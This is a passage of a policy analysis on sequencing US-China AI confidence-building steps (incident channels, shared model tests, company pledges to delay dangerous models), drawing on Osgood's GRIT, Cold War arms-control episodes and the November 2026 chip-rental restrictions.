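The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, saw a consensus emerging among companies in the United States and China and thought it could become an informal route to international rules. The Chinese pledge has no stop clause, which suggests that this consensus was weaker than it seemed. Still, one advantage of working through companies is that they can act faster than governments. Altman replied to Amodei within a day, while Washington and Beijing revived the idea of an incident channel in May 2026 and didn't announce one until September.

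One advantage of company commitments is deniability. If two companies made matching pledges and kept them, the two governments could praise the result and build on it. If one company cheated, neither president would have been duped, and the companies would take most of the political damage from the failed first step.

That protection also makes an American company's pledge weak evidence of what the White House intends. The White House cannot offer the pledge to Beijing as a concession, because it has no power to keep it in force. Chinese officials may not accept this distinction between company and government, given how readily Chinese military researchers treated Google DeepMind's abilities as American state power. They could fully blame Washington when a company drops a pledge, even if they gave it no credit when the company made one. Americans could make the same mistake about China, with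 somewhat better reason, since a ministry's research body organised the Chinese pledge and state-owned companies signed it.

The problem gets worse as the number of companies grows. Suppose that six American companies each have a 90 per cent chance of keeping a pledge for a year, and that each decides independently. The chance that all six keep it is 0.9⁶, or about 53 per cent. If Beijing judges American restraint by the least restrained company, there is nearly an even chance that it will see the pledge broken within the year. In practice, the companies' decisions would affect each other. One company's withdrawal would tempt the others to follow, though public anger at the first might also deter them.

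A narrow, time-limited promise would suit a first step better than a general framework. One American and one Chinese developer could each promise to run their next model through the same 50 simulated attacks on computer networks. If a model completed more than five without human help, its developer would not release it to the public or publish its weights for 90 days. An outside assessor from the developer's own country would run the test and report the score. These figures are invented, and the companies would have to choose the attacks carefully, but anyone could tell whether a developer had released a model early.

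The assessor should switch off the developer's filters when testing an open-weight model but leave them on when testing a closed one. Testing both the same way would either let dangerous open models through or hold back closed ones that are adequately protected.

Neither country would lose much, because delaying a release stops almost no frontier research. By the earlier arithmetic, the loss in days is close to zero. The developer would lose up to 90 days of sales, enough that it might refuse to sign unless its main competitors did too. Because the countries give up so little, a government should treat the exchange as evidence only that two developers kept a modest promise.

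Governments can make such promises firmer without a treaty. California did so by requiring companies to have safety frameworks. The US Federal Trade Commission, which has long treated broken privacy promises as deceiving consumers, might apply the same argument to safety promises. China's regulators could write the threshold at which a company has promised to stop into the registration process. Once either government enforces a pledge, however, dropping it becomes a government act, and the rival government would be entitled to treat it as one.

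## Ordering the steps and responding to the rival's reply

Which step should come first depends partly on cost. A 90-day hold on a dangerous model would reduce its developer's sales, for example, while a test message on an incident channel costs almost nothing. The table compares the small forms of the five candidate steps from Washington's perspective.

| Step | Loss if the rival exploits it | Time to withdraw | What nobody can recall | What it reveals | What would count as a reply |
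|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint text on human control of nuclear weapons | Almost none, since the United States means to keep humans in control anyway | A day | The political credit spent on it | Nothing about equipment | The same text from Beijing on the same day |
| Incident channel | Time wasted on false alarms | A day | Notices already sent | How quickly a government hears from its laboratories | Named duty officers who answer test messages |
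| Joint research, beginning with a definition of an AI incident | Some experts' time | A week | Drafts and comments | Which accidents each side worries about | A team with authority to agree on wording |
| Shared test of an old open-weight model | Staff time and a little computing | A day | Published questions and answers | How skilled the testers are | A full set of answers, including the mistakes |
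| Company promises to delay a dangerous model | Up to 90 days of one developer's sales | Days, if the promise has an exit clause | Customers who have gone elsewhere | The model's score on hacking tests | A similar promise from a Chinese developer, with an outside assessor |

No step in the table would delay US frontier AI development much, so the order depends mainly on which steps make later ones easier.

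The incident channel should come first because the two governments have already agreed to it, and it would help them tell an accident from a betrayal while they try the other steps. A joint text on nuclear weapons needs no staff, so the presidents could publish one the same day. The definition of an incident should follow soon after because the channel needs it. The shared test comes next, since a promise to hold back any model that crosses a threshold means little if testers in the two countries get different scores. The company promises come last because they are the only step that could hold a model back.

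If all this went well, a government could then take a step that delays its own AI development, such as cutting frontier training by 20 per cent for 30 days.

Carla Freeman observes that the stronger party usually has to move first. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, Trump said in September that the United States led China by "at least a year, maybe a year and a half". A country that far ahead would still have a large lead after losing nine days. Trump concluded instead that a leader should not open up its technology to others, but none of the first four steps would require that.

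Beijing may be better placed to go first on the nuclear text. Freeman rates the domestic downside of seeking an agreement on military AI as high for the United States and low for China. Chinese officials could publish a draft and let Trump improve it.

### The case for one larger step

A critic could object that this order wastes a year. In Kydd's model of reassurance, a state that plans to exploit the other side can still take any step too small to hurt it, and so appear trustworthy. A series of small steps also gives ministries and lobbyists many chances to block the process, and a president may be willing to take a political risk over China only once. If AI begins to speed up its own development, a limit that comes after 12 months may be too late.

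The invented figures used earlier allow a rough comparison. If the United States opened with a full halt and China exploited it, the United States would lose 60 days of its lead. Suppose it first took two smaller steps, with possible losses of 9 and 12 days, and went on to the halt only if it had noticed no cheating. If China cheated every time, with a chance *q* of escaping notice at each step, the average loss would be

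9 + 12*q* + 60*q*²

When *q* is 0.5, this comes to 30 days, half the loss from opening with the halt. The small steps increase the total loss only when *q* is above about 0.83.

A patient exploiter would cheat only on the halt, so the United States would lose 60 days whichever way it started. But starting small protects a government against impatient or clumsy cheats, and against a rival whose ministries can't carry out what its leader promised.

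The hardest objection to answer is that gradual steps take too long. The two governments could shorten the gaps between steps, or agree beforehand to skip ahead after a serious AI accident. Either would be safer than risking half the lead on the first step, but a government that expected a decisive breakthrough within months might reasonably still think a gradual sequence too slow.

### Kennedy and Khrushchev in 1963

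The best-known trial of a gradual sequence took place in 1963. Bidgood credits Kennedy with using GRIT and notes that his papers list Osgood's book, including a copy that someone in Ann Arbor, Michigan, sent in. This does not prove that he read it, but the moves look much as Osgood would have wanted:

- **10 June.** In a speech at American University, Kennedy said that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other countries also refrained. He announced talks in Moscow on a test ban. Soviet newspapers printed the speech in full.
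- **11 June.** The Soviet Union dropped its objection to sending UN observers to Yemen, where there was a civil war. The United States then stopped opposing full status for Hungary's delegation at the UN.
- **15 June.** Khrushchev welcomed Kennedy's speech and announced a halt to the production of strategic bombers.
- **20 June.** The two governments signed the hotline memorandum.
- **2 July.** Khrushchev accepted a test ban that left out underground explosions, which avoided the dispute over inspections.
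- **5 August.** The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty.
- **20 September.** Kennedy proposed a joint expedition to the Moon.
- **October.** Kennedy approved the sale of American wheat to the Soviet Union, and both governments supported a UN resolution against placing nuclear weapons in orbit.

Amitai Etzioni treated these months as a partial test of Osgood's theory in *The Kennedy Experiment* (1967). He found that the Soviet Union had reciprocated American gestures, and that tension had fallen before either country gave up much of military value. The exchange slowed in late October, and Kennedy died on 22 November, so nobody knows whether it would have led to larger military concessions.

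Other explanations fit the same dates. The missile crisis had frightened both leaders eight months earlier. Khrushchev was quarrelling openly with China and had reason to want calm in the West. Both superpowers had recently finished large series of atmospheric tests, so pausing meant giving up little. Their diplomats had also been negotiating about a test ban since 1958. Kennedy's speech probably affected the timing and tone, but it is much less clear that it changed what Khrushchev wanted.

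### Other Cold War sequences

On 27 September 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons from around the world and remove tactical nuclear weapons from its surface ships and attack submarines. Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar withdrawals eight days later. The two countries took thousands of warheads out of service without a treaty.

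This is the strongest evidence for a large opening step, but the circumstances were unusual. After the failed coup in Moscow that August, both leaders feared losing control of Soviet weapons scattered across a disintegrating country. Bush was also giving up weapons that his armed forces largely no longer wanted. The withdrawals took place without inspections, and American officials later accused Russia of failing to complete its share, which Russia denied.

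A matched pause can also end suddenly. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all stopped nuclear testing in November 1958 while they negotiated, without inspections. At the end of 1959 President Eisenhower said the United States was free to resume but would give notice first. France, which had never joined the pause, tested its first bomb two months later. On 1 September 1961 the Soviet Union resumed testing, two days after announcing that it would, and carried out more than 50 tests in about two months. It had evidently been preparing for them while it was still negotiating.

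Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, responded on 3 September by offering to ban atmospheric tests without inspections. Khrushchev refused. The United States resumed underground tests within two weeks of the first Soviet explosion but took almost eight months to resume atmospheric ones, because Kennedy hesitated and the preparations took time. A government that pauses AI training should therefore ask how quickly it could restart, and whether its rival could restart sooner. Kennedy said in 1962 that the United States would never again offer an uninspected moratorium.

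The Soviet Union had the opposite experience in the 1980s. Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear tests on 6 August 1985 and invited the United States to join him. The Reagan administration declined, arguing that it needed tests to keep its weapons reliable and that the Soviet Union had just completed a series of its own. The administration responded instead by inviting Soviet experts to measure an American explosion in Nevada. Gorbachev extended the moratorium several times while the United States carried out more than 20 tests. The Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987.

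After more than 18 months, Gorbachev had not changed American policy on nuclear testing, but his persistence did bring a useful response from outside the government. In 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, arranged for scientists to install seismic instruments near the Soviet test site. Their work weakened the claim that Moscow would never allow monitoring on its soil. A step that a government ignores may still interest its scientists or companies.

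The Soviet Union gave its worst reply to an American step after President Nixon renounced biological weapons in November 1969. The United States destroyed its stocks, and both countries joined the Biological Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1975 without provisions for inspection. Meanwhile, the Soviet Union secretly expanded its biological weapons programme until it employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, and Soviet officials blamed the deaths on contaminated meat. Western governments learned the programme's scale only after a senior scientist defected in 1989.

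The Soviet Union took full advantage of Nixon's decision to give up biological weapons. The decision was recoverable because the United States still had nuclear weapons to deter an attack, and its officials doubted that biological weapons were of much military use. But it failed to restrain the Soviet Union, and it might have been disastrous if American security had depended on the Soviet Union doing the same.

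The rival replied quickly in 1963 and 1991 , when it already had its own reasons to do so. In 1985 Washington saw no advantage in replying, and Moscow's persistence did not change its mind. American and Chinese officials should therefore look for steps that the other government already has some reason to match, such as measures to prevent an AI accident it might be blamed for. No one can calculate a success rate from the historical record, because writers on GRIT tend to choose famous cases and leave out gestures that nobody noticed.

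### What experiments and event counts add

Experiments can compare strategies more fairly than history can. Lindskold and Collins had individuals and small groups play a repeated prisoner's dilemma against a programmed opponent. In this game, each side gains by exploiting the other, but both do better by cooperating than by exploiting each other. Both individuals and groups cooperated more often when the opponent used GRIT than when it used tit-for-tat.

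Lindskold and other colleagues later tested the strategy on people who had already behaved competitively (1983) and in games that had begun in a hostile climate (1986). They again found that it could draw out cooperation. These results are encouraging because the obvious worry about GRIT is that it works only on people who are already friendly.

The programmed opponent always did what it announced, though, and the players could see this at once. Neither side could cheat in secret, as a government could by building a biological weapon or training a model in a hidden data centre. The experiments are good evidence that announcements and persistence affect how people respond, but they provide little evidence about how often governments would cheat.

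Joshua Goldstein and John Freeman studied real governments in *Three-Way Street* (1990). They used event data, in which researchers code thousands of reported acts by how friendly or hostile they are. One of their data sets uses a 15-point scale that runs from voluntary union between countries to full-scale war. They turned the scores into six series, one for how each of the United States, the Soviet Union and China behaved toward each of the other two. They then estimated how each government responded to the others, after allowing for its own past behaviour.

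They found that the three powers often answered each other in kind, but that policy also had a great deal of inertia. A single friendly act therefore tended to have little effect, and a sustained series of initiatives offered more hope. This supports Osgood's advice to continue even without an immediate reply.

Event data have a serious gap because they include only what newspapers and other public sources reported. They would include the Soviet signature on the Biological Weapons Convention as cooperation but omit the secret Soviet weapons programme. Two governments could therefore appear to reciprocate while at least one was cheating.

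### The chip restrictions of November 2026

Any sequence of steps between Washington and Beijing will have to survive disputes over other matters. The two governments already had a matched, temporary trade exchange in place in the autumn of 2026. At Busan in October 2025, the United States cut tariffs on Chinese goods from 57 to 47 per cent and paused an expansion of its export controls, while China paused its newest restrictions on rare earths for a year, according to The Diplomat's *Trump, Xi Tackle Trade War in ‘Truly Great Meeting’* (2025). A tacit bargain helped sustain the truce, in which Washington held off on new technology restrictions and Chinese minerals kept flowing, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026).

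On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department announced a rule to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced chips abroad. According to The Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026), suppliers need a licence to send such chips to any data centre worldwide that gives Chinese companies access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", roughly equal to 760 Nvidia H100 chips. They also need one for most shipments to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. The rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen.

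This would seriously hurt China if Washington enforced it. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had forecast that by the end of 2027 nearly a third of China's advanced computing would come from rented data centres overseas. None of the five candidate steps offers Beijing anything of comparable value.

The rule had domestic causes. According to The Korea Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it after reports that the Commerce Department had failed to stop chip smuggling. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was leading the AI talks with China and discussing AI safety with Vice-Premier He Lifeng while his department helped to restrict China's computing, so a Chinese official could hardly regard the two policies as unrelated.

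China's first reply came on 17 November, when its Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures "if the US persists" but also asked for consultations, as The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions* reported. Xi then gave Trump a rare airport welcome and told him that disagreements they could not resolve at once "should be managed constructively", according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*.

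On 24 November China extended its suspension of a ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States until 27 January 2027. The trade researcher Zhou Mi called this a sign of "continued goodwill and flexibility" in Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026). Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, an American think tank, was more cautious in VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026). She said exporters still needed licences, the ban on sales to military users remained, and the new date roughly matched the end of the trade truce.

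It is unclear what China was replying to, if anything. The extension came five days after the summit. It also came hours after Trump helped Jensen Huang, an opponent of strict chip controls, return as head of Nvidia, according to The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026). China may have been rewarding either event, or simply protecting a truce it needed. The United States would have learned more if China had said which American act it was answering.

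The next day the United States announced plans for new tariffs on several trading partners over excess manufacturing capacity, including 20 per cent on China. Anyone in Beijing who had argued for extending the suspension could have concluded that Washington had answered restraint with a penalty. China again asked for talks while reserving the right to respond.

A pair of governments that copied each other strictly could not survive many episodes like this. Suppose that each government cooperates after a friendly act, except for a small chance *e* that an unrelated quarrel or a misreading spoils its move. After a hostile act, it cooperates anyway with probability *g*. In the long run, the share of cooperative moves is

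*g* / (*g* + *e*)

If *e* is 5 per cent and the governments cooperate after a hostile act only by mistake, also 5 per cent of the time, they end up cooperating in half their moves. If they overlook one hostile act in three, they cooperate in about 87 per cent of moves. These numbers are invented, and a government that overlooks too much invites exploitation, but some forgiveness is clearly useful when accidents and domestic politics keep disrupting cooperation.

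Beijing showed some of this forgiveness in its response to the chip rule. It objected and said what it might do, but continued mineral exports and the AI talks. It also had selfish reasons for restraint. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the investment bank Natixis, said in a Bloomberg report carried by The Straits Times that China needed to stop a spiral of export controls and that Trump was Xi's best option. An exploiter that expected a better deal later might have behaved the same way.

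A government about to take an unfriendly measure in the middle of a sequence should avoid the days around a joint step, warn the other side privately, explain the measure's purpose, and say that its AI safety commitments still stand. If it can't postpone the announcement, it may be able to postpone some of the effects. The Commerce Department is taking comments on the chip rule until 18 January 2027, and Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) notes that existing providers have 90 days to obtain a licence, which gives them until 17 February. Washington could use these dates to clarify or narrow the rule, and Beijing could wait for them before choosing countermeasures.

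### How to answer each kind of reply

Osgood let the rival choose the form of its reply, so a government first has to decide whether it has received one. The best sign is a statement from the rival that its act is a reply. Without one, officials should count the act as a reply only if the rival probably wouldn't have done it anyway.

If the rival **matches the step**, limiting or exposing itself about as much as the first government did, the next step can be larger. The possible loss should at most double from one step to the next, and the whole sequence should stay within a limit fixed at the start, in case the rival is cooperating on small steps only to exploit a larger one.

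**A partial match** will probably be the most common reply. For example, China might name duty officers for the incident channel who answer only half the test messages. Washington should acknowledge what China has done, privately raise what is missing, and take another step of about the same size. OpenAI's reply to Anthropic on outside evaluators was also partial, and a partner that stopped at the first shortfall would have lost the assessments that did begin.

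If the rival doesn't respond, a government can indefinitely keep offering steps that require no sacrifice, but it should stop making sacrifices after two have gone unanswered. Gorbachev could be sure that Washington had heard him, but a government today may not have that assurance. Before deciding that the rival has refused, it should ask through a private contact whether the rival noticed the step and has anyone with authority to answer.

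If the rival exploits a step, the response should be quick and narrow. Officials should look for a second, independent source of evidence, and ask the rival for an explanation unless asking would endanger a spy or a secret sensor. Once they are satisfied that the exploitation occurred, they should end that step the same day and state the conditions for resuming it. For example, if Chinese testers used an American model's answers to train another model, Washington should stop the shared testing but keep the incident channel open. Punishing China in every field would also close the channel that the two governments need to contain the dispute.

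Secret cheating remains the hardest case, because a government can't respond to what it never discovers. It then has to rely on having chosen, as Nixon did, steps whose losses it can bear if the rival cheats.

### A twelve-month illustration

The following plan is illustrative, and neither government has proposed it. It starts at the G20 summit in Miami on 14–15 December 2026 (BOL News, *China extends key mineral export relief in U.S. trade dispute*). The possible losses are based on the hypothetical American lead of 120 days.

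| Date | Step | Possible American loss | Condition for going on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14–15 December 2026 | Trump and Xi publish one short text on nuclear decisions and name the officials in charge of the incident channel | None at the frontier | Both versions match |
| 8 January 2027 | The two desks begin daily test messages, two days before the trade truce expires | None | – |
| 29 January | **First review** | – | Each desk has answered nine in ten messages within an hour |
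| 1 February to 30 April | A joint team defines an AI incident; both countries' testers run the same questions on an old open-weight model | Staff time | – |
| 14 May | **Second review** | – | Both sides have published the definition and their full test results |
| 1 June | One American and one Chinese developer promise to delay dangerous models for 90 days | Sales, but almost no research time | – |
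| 15 September | **Third review** | – | Assessors in both countries have reported, and neither developer has broken its promise |
| 1 October | Washington announces a 20 per cent cut in frontier training at all its leading laboratories, and invites a reply in any form | None yet | – |
| 1 to 30 November | The cut takes place, with outside auditors | At most 9 days | – |
| 14 December | **Final review** | – | A Chinese reply of similar weight would justify a larger step in 2028 |

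The first review comes after both the truce and the minerals suspension are due to expire, so officials would know by then whether the talks could survive a trade dispute. The plan schedules no announcement for the week of 17 February, when the chip rule's grace period ends and Beijing will have a new reason to complain. Washington would also need either the laboratories' consent to the November cut or a new law, and it should secure one of them before announcing anything.

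A few stopping rules would limit the damage if the sequence went wrong:

- The United States takes no further costly step if the possible losses so far, added to those of the next step, would exceed 24 days.
- If the conditions at a review are not met, the next step waits for 60 days while the current one continues.
- After two failed reviews in a row, only the channel and the nuclear text remain.
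- A military crisis or a fatal AI accident freezes new steps for 30 days but leaves the incident channel open.
- The training cut ends on its date unless Washington openly renews it.

Agreeing on the numbers before the first step matters more than the exact numbers chosen. Written conditions make it harder for an official who has promised success to accept weak replies, and for an opponent of the talks to call any delay a betrayal. Washington should tell Beijing the dates and the general conditions but keep its 24-day limit private, because if Beijing wanted to exploit the process and knew the limit, it could plan to use all 24 days.

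### Can the relationship bear this much?

Chris McGuire thinks the September summit may have reached the limit of what the relationship can accommodate, and his view deserves some weight. In mid-November the incident channel was still not working, according to unnamed sources in Head Topics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to China as Trump Meets Xi*. In the Bloomberg report that also quoted Garcia Herrero, Zhu Feng of Nanjing University said the Shenzhen summit would not change America's decision to compete with China. The new Congress that meets in January may press for stricter chip controls, which would make any concession to Beijing harder to defend.

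On 20 November Trump went further than he had in September, saying that he and Xi would "do some joint guardrails", but he gave no details or dates, as KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reported. According to Xinhua, the two sides also agreed at Shenzhen to draw up an action plan for their relationship. The first few steps could go into that plan without much new negotiation. China extended the minerals suspension despite the chip rule, which suggests that the relationship can bear some strain, though so far only when both economies have a direct interest in keeping the truce.

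McGuire's limit probably lies in the middle of the illustrative plan. The steps up to May mostly put existing agreements into practice or involve public information. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told VOA that the most realistic aim was a conversation about how each country sees the risks, which is even less ambitious than those steps. The November training cut would be a different kind of commitment, and Trump's present position rules it out. The Chinese trade scholar Cui Fan describes the American aim in Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) as managing risks jointly while keeping a technological advantage. Washington could take every step up to September without giving up that aim.

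This makes it likely that harmless steps will replace restraint. For example, the Limited Test Ban Treaty ended most radioactive fallout from American and Soviet tests, which was well worth doing, but it also removed much of the public pressure to stop testing. The United States then carried out more nuclear tests, all underground, than it had before the treaty. An incident channel could have a similar effect if it made voters and legislators feel that their governments had dealt with the danger.

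Neither government is offering a limit on training in place of the harmless steps, so refusing those steps would not bring restraint any closer. A better safeguard is to schedule the first real limit at the start and to report at each review how many days of training or release each country has given up. In the illustrative plan, that number would be zero until June. It could stay at zero through October, because the developers' promises restrict nothing unless a model crosses the threshold. If Washington then cancelled the November cut, it should say that it had spent the year improving crisis communication.
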